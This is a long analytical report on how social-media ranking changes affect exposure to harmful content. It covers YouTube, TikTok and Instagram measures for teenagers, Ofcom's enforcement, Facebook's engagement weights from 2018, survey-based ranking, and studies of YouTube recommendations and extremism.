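In a 2026 letter to the UK regulator Ofcom, YouTube says its "dispersion model" reduces repeated recommendations of some categories of video that teenagers can still see. These include social aggression, unrealistic financial advice, and videos that compare or idealise body types, fitness or weight. The company's reason is that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they keep seeing idealised standards. But YouTube says it removes videos that promote self-harm or eating disorders.

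The table shows how two invented rules would change Meta's Instagram figures, assuming every teenager is average for their group. A general penalty halves the share of body-focused posts for everyone, while a limit on repetition caps that share at one post in 20.

| Share of body-focused posts | Teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies | Other teenagers | All teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Meta measured it | 10.5% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
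| Halved for everyone | 5.3% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Capped at 5% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.6% |

Both rules give the vulnerable group about the same protection. Halving removes more posts in total and leaves the threefold gap unchanged. The cap leaves other teenagers' feeds alone, so it probably reduces usefulness less, and it doesn't require the platform to know who is vulnerable. It makes most sense if the tenth self-harm or eating-disorder video in an evening does more damage than the first. It is unsuitable for content that can be dangerous in a single viewing, such as instructions for self-harm.

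YouTube told Ofcom that its systems "deliver a net positive for younger users", a claim about effects as well as exposure, but its published letter contains no measurements of either. The letter also gives no figures for how many similar videos the model allows or how the model affected watch time.

TikTok has had a similar policy for longer. In 2021 it said it would break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and sadness, which may be harmless singly but not in bulk. It explained its current measures to Ofcom in a confidential letter, so outsiders have little to check. The audit by Saffari and Pierri measures the harmful share of all videos, which doesn't test dispersal, because a feed can spread out its harmful videos and still show just as many. A proper test would train accounts to like one of the restricted topics, then check whether a video on that topic makes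 the next one more likely to be on it too. Running the same test with a topic that TikTok doesn't restrict, such as cookery, would show how much difference the policy makes.

### Instagram's filters for teenagers

Instagram relies more on filtering by topic. Since 2024 it has placed users under 18 in Teen Accounts, which limit sensitive content more strictly by default. In October 2025 Meta said it would also try to keep what minors see in line with the American PG-13 film rating. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025. He described the internal study as proof that Meta is committed to understanding young people's experiences.

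The halving, if accurate, is a real reduction in exposure, but Stone gave no definition or comparison group. The figure presumably counts posts that Meta's tools detected as age-restricted. If the tools miss most sensitive posts, halving the detected ones may change a teenager's feed only slightly.

Outside tests predate the October change. For *Scary Feeds*, a report by the American campaign group Accountable Tech, young volunteers tested five new Teen Accounts for two weeks in spring 2025. Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five and body-image or disordered-eating content to four, although the default controls were on. The filter therefore missed some content, but the test can't establish how often. Four out of five is statistically compatible with anything from about 28% to 99% of such accounts, and an account shown one post in two weeks would count the same as one shown a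 hundred. The test also had no adult accounts for comparison, so it can't rule out that the filter removed most of the material.

In September 2025, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and four nonprofit groups called Instagram's safety measures for teenagers "woefully ineffective", according to AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025). They were judging the safety measures in general, not only what the feed recommends.

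### Whether less exposure improves health

Stone's figure and the test accounts measure exposure. Effects on health are harder to study, and researchers have mostly not studied them. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review, reports that the most common method in research on eating-disorder material on TikTok is qualitative analysis of video content. Another review, *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, cites evidence that social media use can increase body dissatisfaction and disordered eating. This is a reason to expect that teenagers would benefit from seeing less of the worst material, but it doesn't show how much a given ranking change would help.

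A company could test a cap by randomly assigning vulnerable teenagers to feeds with or without it and following them for several months. If Meta had split its 223 teenagers into two groups, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.38 SD or more, which is far bigger than ranking changes normally have on broad outcomes. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would take nearly 800 vulnerable teenagers. At the rate in Meta's survey, finding that many would mean screening about 4,000, which would be much easier for a company with Instagram's user base than for a university. The same trial could measure retention and satisfaction to show whether the cap makes the feed less useful to these teenagers.

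### What British law requires of the feed

The UK's Online Safety Act has required services to protect children from harmful content since 25 July 2025, and Ofcom enforces it. The strictest rules cover pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, which services must not make available to under-18s at all (Ofcom, 2026). Services also must not push other harmful content, such as abuse, violence and dangerous challenges, into children's feeds.

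Ofcom's codes turn this into rules for recommender systems. According to *Volume 1 overview scope and regulatory approach*, which introduces the codes, a service with a medium or high risk of such content must configure its algorithms so that children aren't presented with the most harmful kinds, and must take appropriate action on the rest. In the scoring formula, the first rule is an infinite penalty and the second can be a finite one. Companies may use other methods that work equally well. Compliance with the Act also depends on their "systems and processes" and whether these are proportionate, so a child seeing a self-harm video doesn't by itself prove a breach.

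Ofcom surveyed children before and after the duties began. In November and December 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing or hearing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, about the same as in March and April, according to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). When asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling their feed, the most common way they came across it.

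Those figures are weak evidence about self-harm or eating-disorder content in particular. The most common kinds were bullying (62%) and hateful content (51%), much of which could come from classmates in a group chat, where changing ranking weights would have no effect. Exposure to the rarer and more dangerous kinds could fall without noticeably changing the total.

The measure also doesn't reflect how much harmful content each child sees, because it counts every child who saw any. *Towards an Automated Framework* cites an estimate that the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, or about 2,500 in four weeks. If one video in 500 were harmful, scattered at random, 99% of such users would see at least one. If TikTok halved that rate, 92% still would. Platforms could therefore have cut exposure a lot while barely changing this kind of statistic. The flat result rules out a dramatic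 clean-up, but not a substantial reduction for the teenagers who see the most.

In Ofcom's (2026) survey, 53% of secondary-school children who had seen harmful content recalled seeing it on TikTok, 36% on YouTube, 34% on Instagram and 31% on Facebook. These shares don't rank the platforms by risk, because they depend partly on how many children use each service and for how long.

In March 2026 Ofcom demanded safer feeds from the biggest services. Meta promised to extend Instagram's film-style content settings to teenagers on Facebook. TikTok and YouTube made no new commitments and said their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom said it was "deeply concerned", and a TikTok spokesperson called the regulator's criticism "very disappointing", according to Decision Marketing's *Ofcom slams TikTok and YouTube online safety failings*. When Ofcom published these replies in May, it had already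 required all three companies to give it details of how their recommender systems work, and it was examining their answers. It was also considering using powers to observe those systems in operation, which could provide the evidence on settings that outside audits lack.

On 16 July 2026 the regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) covers the company's systems for keeping harmful content from children and its methods for identifying which users are children. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom stressed that it had reached no conclusion and would probably need at least three months to gather evidence.

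A limit for teenagers protects only those whom the platform recognises as teenagers. TikTok estimates age partly from behaviour, and Ofcom suspects that models of this kind miss a significant proportion of children. *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026) reports that Kate Davies, Ofcom's director for strategy and research, said the method is "not in our guidance as an effective method of age check". TikTok replied that it was confident it met its obligations and that its approach was in line with that of major competitors.

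Filtering harmful videos from teenagers' feeds takes several steps, and the losses at each step compound. Suppose a platform recognises 70% of its teenage users, its classifier catches half of the harmful videos, and its ranking keeps 80% of those out of the feed. Teenagers' exposure then falls by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28%. Raising the ranking penalty until it blocks every flagged video would increase the reduction only to 35%, because the platform would still miss 30% of teenagers and half of the harmful videos.

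Ofcom published its first statutory report on content harmful to children in October 2026. The share of children encountering such content had not changed significantly in the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. It again identified personalised feeds as a common route to harmful content, but did not establish that they were the reason the share had stayed level.

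Ofcom also recommended adding two kinds of content to the class that services must not push to children: content that stigmatises body types or physical features, and content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom had already classed both as harmful in *Volume 2 the causes and impacts of online harms to children*, largely because of their effects on children who see them in high volumes. If the government agrees, British law will cover some of the posts that Meta counted as eating-disorder adjacent, and platforms will have a legal reason to limit repetition as well as filter single posts.

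## Facebook: changes to the ranking weights from 2018

Outsiders rarely see what happens when a company changes one weight in its ranking formula, and Facebook is the best-documented exception. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents. Journalists used them to work out how the company had set its weights since 2017 and what its data scientists found when the weights changed. The published accounts often give the direction of an effect but not its size.

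### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank its main feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and warned that time spent on Facebook would fall. The company also had a business reason, according to internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reviewed for the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

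Facebook measured success with a point system and ordered the feed to collect as many points as possible.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. According to an internal document reported by KEYT, people cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This is a good argument for the friend multipliers but a weaker one for making a comment worth 30 likes.

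With these weights, a 1% chance of a significant comment counts as much as a 30% chance of a like. The points also don't depend on tone, so a furious comment counts as much as a kind one.

The change achieved much of what the business wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly found more people using Facebook each day. The evidence that it benefited users is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people, which compared the new ranking with a six-month holdout, found no difference in general well-being, the outcome Zuckerberg had said he wanted to improve.

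Facebook's researchers soon warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula weighted heavily. This correlation doesn't show that the formula increased such content, and Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much more of it people saw after January 2018. A 2019 report by the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. But as Nieman Lab pointed out, such articles might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

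Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", because some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the memos' narrower claim that the new weights had made public content on Facebook worse.

### How publishers and parties adapted

Tests on a small share of users couldn't have shown how publishers would respond to the new weights, so Facebook found out after the launch, partly from complaints.

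In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Articles about animals and self-care were reaching few people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in the matter because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

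Political parties described the same pressure. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

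The 80% figure is the party's own estimate, and politicians have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their hostility. Outside measurements are also difficult to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017.

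A larger study, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026), examined posts going back to 2012 from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. It projected the trend from before the 2018 change forward to estimate what would have happened without it. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed. These figures imply that the pages and groups published about 13% fewer posts than projected in the first year, with nearly all of the shortfall in non-political posts.

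Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data include posts whether or not they appeared in feeds, so the study is better evidence of what pages published than of what people saw. Perhaps pages about hobbies and entertainment posted less once fewer people saw their posts. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the change, and its four-year window includes the pandemic and the 2020 election.

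Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this kind of effect has had too little attention. People who post learn which messages a ranking system rewards, so the system can change what is available to everyone even if it changes no individual's beliefs. A company therefore may not get the old feed back just by restoring the old weights, because publishers would have to relearn what works.

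### The angry reaction

In 2017, a year before the MSI change, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than tapping the like button and so showed a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported what happened next in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

| Date | Weight of "angry" (likes) | Weight of "love" and "sad" (likes) |
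|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and toxic political posts. Some people used the angry button to object to posts, as Zuckerberg had once encouraged in a public reply to a user. But each click made Facebook show more posts of the same kind. In July 2019 staff began circulating a proposal to count each of several reactions as one like or as nothing. Facebook rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because it didn't want to distinguish between emotions.

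When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, in September 2020, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off after all, but they don't say how large the reductions were or how long the test ran. Facebook also adjusted other signals around the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to game the ranking because even a full stop counted as 15 likes.

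A commentary from the Cato Institute objected that "love" was used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and therefore had far more influence on the feed. That ratio is correct. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times in a typical week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for each emoji, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons.

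But those clicks were concentrated on certain posts. If a post gets 1,000 angry reactions and 500 likes, the angry reactions account for 5,000 of its 5,500 points. Anger added almost nothing to the score of a typical post but a great deal to the scores of some of the worst ones, so removing its weight affected few of the posts that people came to Facebook for. This probably explains why the change had so few drawbacks.

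High weights also undermined Facebook's demotions. If its systems flagged a post as bad, they might cut its score in half. The average score was a few hundred, and halving that pushed a post well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving those scores still left the posts at the top. Live video, which Facebook wanted to promote, could have a weight of up to 600, and an internal document linked this to "ultra-rapid virality" for some low-quality videos. Facebook capped that weight at 60 only as an emergency measure after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

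### Comments and reshares further down the chain

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist also proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. The data scientist argued that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them. Facebook would not have had to judge whether a post was true, because the proposal depended only on how far the post had spread. Hagey and Horwitz do not report any measured effect of the proposal on harm or engagement.

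The team later turned to a term in the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank highly for someone with little interest in it, because that person's friends might pass it on to people who would argue about it.

In early tests, reducing this term for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Again, the published account includes no percentages and no figure for any loss of engagement. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. She reported afterwards that he was open to testing it but had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI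 impact."

The condition was hard to meet because MSI counts interactions, including comments and reshares. If a change makes posts less likely to spread through long chains of reshares, people will reshare them less, and MSI, the company's main measure of success, will fall. That fall would show that the change was working as intended, but wouldn't by itself show that the feed had become less useful to anyone.

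Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such problems. In August 2021 Facebook began extending tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

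### Posts "bad for the world"

Facebook's clearest choice between reducing harm and keeping engagement came in 2020. The company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Cunningham and colleagues add that the pattern was strongest in the top 1% or 2% of posts by reach.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, reports that engineers used the answers to train a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and the feed demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", or visits to the app or site. The team then tried demoting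 a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

The article gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. If 100 of every 1,000 posts people view are bad for the world, the strong version demotes the worst 50 and prevents 80% of their views, so people see 40 fewer bad posts and sessions fall by 0.2%. The weak version demotes all 100 but prevents only 20% of their views, so people see 20 fewer bad posts and sessions don't fall.

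Neither version is better on both measures, so both could lie on the trade-off curve. Choosing between them means deciding how many sessions to give up for a given reduction in harm. Switching from the weak version to the strong one removes 20 more bad posts per 1,000 and loses 0.2% of sessions. A company that won't accept any loss of sessions launches the weak version, however many bad posts the strong one would remove. Judging by the internal summary, Facebook was close to this position. Its spokesman Joe Osborne replied that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent".

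How much usefulness was lost also depends on whether sessions measure usefulness. People may have valued some of the lost visits, perhaps because they enjoyed arguing about politics, and may have been glad to skip others. The Times article mentions no satisfaction survey that could separate the two.

Facebook reduced harmful content by using other feedback about posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day test in 2020 in which the company ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers when asked whether a post was worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a 2022 test, Facebook added a model that predicted which posts people would dislike, based on signals such as clicks on the "X" in a post's corner. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, and users' own ratings of posts in the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure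 for lost engagement in either test.

### Fewer notifications

The early tests of the strong "bad for the world" model may also have been too short to give accurate results. Facebook had evidence of this problem from an experiment on notifications, the alerts that prompt people to return to the app.

The company sent one group of users only the few notifications it predicted they would find most relevant. At first these people used Facebook less, as the team expected. The team suspected that the trade-off was avoidable, because more satisfied users should eventually come back more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually rose again, and by the end this group was using Facebook more than the group with the usual number of notifications. The team published the result in 2022, in a post quoted by the blog article *Analytics at Meta* (2023), but the quoted passage gives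 no figure for the final gain.

This experiment changed notifications, not the feed's ranking, but the reason for the reversal probably applies to both. Removing notifications immediately loses the taps they would have received. The benefit takes longer, because people have to notice that the remaining notifications are worth opening and then change their habits. A two-week test therefore captures nearly all of the loss but little of the benefit.

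*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to produce half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the part of the effect still to come shrinks by a constant percentage each day, only about 28% of the total has appeared after two weeks.

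Suppose, to use invented figures, that a change immediately reduces visits by 0.5% but eventually adds back 0.8%. Visits would be down about 0.3% after two weeks, back to their original level after about six weeks, and up 0.3% after a year. A company that ran only short tests would reject this change, even though it was good for both its users and its business.

Such reversals are rare, however. Most workshop participants didn't think they were a common problem, and thought published work overrepresented them because they make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But Facebook's notifications test took a year, so the Netflix figure can't rule out reversals that take longer than two months to appear.

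Changes to content quality or relevance are one of the usual kinds of exception. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse, people initially searched more, because they had to rephrase their queries, and then gradually came back less often. Facebook's clickbait penalties, which looked harmful after a month and beneficial after two years, are also changes of this kind, as are demotions of posts that are bad for the world. Under the strong version, sessions might have recovered or kept falling, and Facebook would have needed a long holdout to find out. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

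A company can also avoid some of the loss by choosing more carefully which notifications to cut. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had built a model to identify which notifications made a real difference to whether a particular user visited. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

### Less politics, then more again

Facebook's largest use of its ranking weights after 2018 was to reduce political content. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests that February in *Political Content in Feeds*, saying that users didn't want politics to take over their feeds. By July 2022, Facebook was putting less weight on comments and shares for political posts worldwide. In surveys, people with the new ranking said they saw less content they did not find valuable.

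Facebook went further than that description suggested and removed those two signals from the ranking of civic posts altogether, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible To Do Well*. Staff considered this "defensible" because it required no judgement about viewpoints and no error-prone classifier of bad posts, although it still needed a classifier to identify political posts. The change also reduced usage. Facebook considered muting all recommendations of political content but backed away from that, according to an excerpt on Election Law Blog.

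Meta's figures for the share of political content on Facebook are hard to compare. In February 2021 the company said political content made up about 6% of what American users saw, a figure Nieman Lab quoted at the time. It later changed the number in the announcement to 3%, and in April 2023 it said "less than 3%". Some of the apparent halving could come from a different way of counting.

Outside data leave little doubt that the reach of news fell. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 American news organizations and found that reactions to their posts fell by about 78% over those years. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as shops and sports leagues, rose. Low-quality outlets, which had been getting the most reactions around elections, lost the most, but reactions to reliable outlets also fell steeply.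 This drop in news was a crude way to reduce misinformation because people also lost much of the accurate news.

In January 2025 Meta reversed the policy. "We're bringing back civic content," Zuckerberg said in a video quoted by Combs (2025) in *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*. The company now treats political posts more like other posts and lets users choose to see fewer of them, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*.

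Average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193 around the reversal, and Talaga and colleagues found the increase only among low- and medium-quality outlets. But their data stop in mid-February 2025, and the start of Donald Trump's second term could explain some of the rise. Reactions are also only an indirect measure of what people saw.

View counts from Italy run until November 2025, so they cover more of the time after the reversal. In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) found that posts by re-elected members of parliament fell from about 53,000 views each to 15,000 under the policy, then recovered to 35,000 after it ended. A group of accounts that he classes as extremist, mostly anti-establishment and sceptical of vaccines, lost only 24% of their views per post. By the later phase of the policy, these accounts were posting 61.5% more than before. Their total weekly views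 rose by about 14% even though each post got fewer, while the re-elected members' total fell by 80%. Giglietto couldn't establish whether the extremist accounts were responding to the policy. After the reversal, their views per post stayed low and they posted at more than twice their original rate.

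## YouTube and Pinterest: ranking by surveys and quality ratings

Facebook's point system scored a post by what people did with it, regardless of what they thought of it afterwards. A platform can also ask users what they thought of a post, or hire raters to judge it, and include the answers in the score. Facebook tried the survey method with its "bad for the world" survey. YouTube has used both methods for years, and Pinterest has promoted them to the rest of the industry.

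### From a few answers to a score for everyone

In its early years YouTube relied heavily on clicks to rank videos, so a misleading title could help a video as much as good content. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time also includes the hours people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so the company trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would have rated each video. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

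Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the same method in more detail. Each day Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks users one question: how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers convert the five-point answers to yes or no and use them to train a small model, whose inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like or a share. This model estimates the probability that the user would be satisfied with the video, and Facebook includes that estimate as another term in the ranking score.

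Suppose video A scores 0.50 on predicted engagement and has a 30% chance of satisfying the user, while video B scores 0.40 and has an 80% chance. B ranks above A once the weight on satisfaction exceeds 0.2 (0.10 ÷ 0.50).

Users said that only 48% of the videos Meta's older rules had matched to their interests were in fact a match. The survey model raised this to 63%. In a test on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by only 0.34%. So the feed became more useful but hardly less harmful, probably because the survey was about interests. Facebook's "worth your time" survey, by contrast, noticeably reduced views of misinformation.

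### Who answers, and when

Survey responses are scarce. The video service described in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) shows a questionnaire on only about 0.5% of video views, to avoid annoying people with interruptions, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. This produces less than one response per 10,000 views, so a video with 5,000 views most likely gets none.

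People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024), a paper on surveys in video feeds, corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting. A separate model estimates how likely each user is to answer, and each answer counts in inverse proportion to that likelihood.

| Group | Surveyed | Answered | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| Light users | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |

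The raw satisfaction rate is 34 out of 50, or 68%. Heavy users are four times as likely to answer, so each light user's answer should count four times as much, which lowers the rate to 57.5%. The correction works only for differences the model can detect. If contented light users answer more often than discontented ones, 57.5% is still too high. The correction also puts a lot of weight on just ten light users.

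With so little data, the predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such a weak prediction is nearly useless for a single viewer and video, but it could still improve the overall mix across billions of recommendations. Several platforms also found that the same model's performance differed between subjects, such as cats and politics.

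Activists can't organise to flood a survey with answers, as they can with likes and reports, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask.

The benefits can also be slow to appear. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began demoting them. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group by three months. YouTube puts the eventual gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

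### YouTube's "borderline" videos

Satisfaction surveys do not identify a false video if the viewer likes it. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is delighted by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It says that on subjects such as news and science, it can put its own judgement of quality above clicks, watch time and survey answers.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures. It said the change would apply to less than 1% of its content and wouldn't remove any videos.

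The ratings come from people outside the company, who follow public guidelines. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each video they evaluate gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. The raters consider whether a video is inaccurate or misleading, insensitive or intolerant, and harmful or potentially harmful. YouTube combines their judgements into a score and trains a classifier to predict those judgements. The classifier can process hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and the ranking demotes videos that the classifier labels borderline.

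Late in 2019 YouTube reported that, after more than 30 changes, US watch time of this content from "non-subscribed recommendations" had dropped by an average of 70%. It compared 28 days in September and October with January, when the demotions began.

The figure covers only watch time that came from recommendations, not from search, subscriptions or links on other sites. If recommendations had supplied 40% of borderline watch time in January 2019 and nothing else changed, a 70% cut would reduce the total by 28%. YouTube hasn't published the actual share for that month, though it wrote in 2021 that borderline videos by then got most of their views from sources other than recommendations. The figure also covers only one country, and it is an average, so it doesn't show whether the heaviest viewers cut back as much as everyone else.

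YouTube also did not compare viewers with and without the demotions, as it had for tabloid videos, so some of the fall could reflect a change in the news or in what people uploaded. And if the company used the same classifier to demote borderline videos and to count them, any video the classifier missed would have been neither demoted nor counted. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* pointed out that little public evidence supported the company's claims.

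Even so, a large drop is plausible, because YouTube risked little watch time by making the change. Borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched on YouTube, less than meditation videos. Even if viewers had replaced none of that time with other videos, YouTube would have lost under 1% of its watch time, unless some of them left the site. The company later set a target of keeping borderline views from recommendations below 0.5% of all views, which would allow up to five million such views in every billion.

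### Do recommendations lead people to extremist videos?

Independent researchers have mostly studied extremist or partisan channels. These overlap with YouTube's borderline category but aren't the same, so the studies don't directly test the 70% claim. The studies are better evidence on who reaches these channels' videos and how.

*Systematic review*, which summarises research on YouTube's recommendations, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. In one, viewers of anti-extremist campaign videos could reach extremist ones within two clicks, though this doesn't show that many people do. Another study in the review used a browser plug-in to record what people watched, and found that 9.2% of participants had viewed a video from an extremist channel. So even if extremist videos make up a small share of total viewing, a sizeable minority of people can still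 watch them.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used test accounts to examine what YouTube recommends to partisan viewers. The accounts followed trails of recommendations, and the researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). Along the trail, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right-wing ones. The system gave partisans plenty of what they already watched, but its recommendations became only slightly more extreme.

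Neither kind of study can separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's own taste. Records of real viewing don't show what people would have watched without recommendations, and test accounts don't reflect a real viewer's taste. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods by building automated accounts, or bots, that replayed the viewing histories of real Americans. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022.

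For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules instead. One always took the top recommendation beside the video, one took a random video from the top 30 in that sidebar, and one took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the real person's videos. A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the algorithm would have supplied.

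The gap was positive for all three rules and largest for the homepage. It was small for people who watched mainly centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right video in the first half. Under the top-recommendation rule, the baseline gap was 0.029 on the researchers' partisanship scale, and each far-right video added about 0.003, so thirty such videos would roughly quadruple it, other things equal. For people who watched a lot of far-right video, following the recommendations led to milder videos than their own choices did.

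In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. So YouTube adjusts fairly quickly when someone's viewing changes, but a person trying to give up a habit would keep seeing related videos on the homepage, which opens first.

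The experiments have three weaknesses. The real histories include videos that people found through earlier recommendations, so what the researchers call preference may partly reflect the algorithm, just as a chronological feed on X includes accounts that people found through the ranked feed. A bot choosing at random from 30 videos also behaves differently from a partisan, who would pick the most appealing one. Finally, the researchers appear to have classified people by all 120 videos, including the 60 later ones used for comparison. Selecting people whose later viewing was far right guarantees a fairly partisan benchmark, which could exaggerate the gap.

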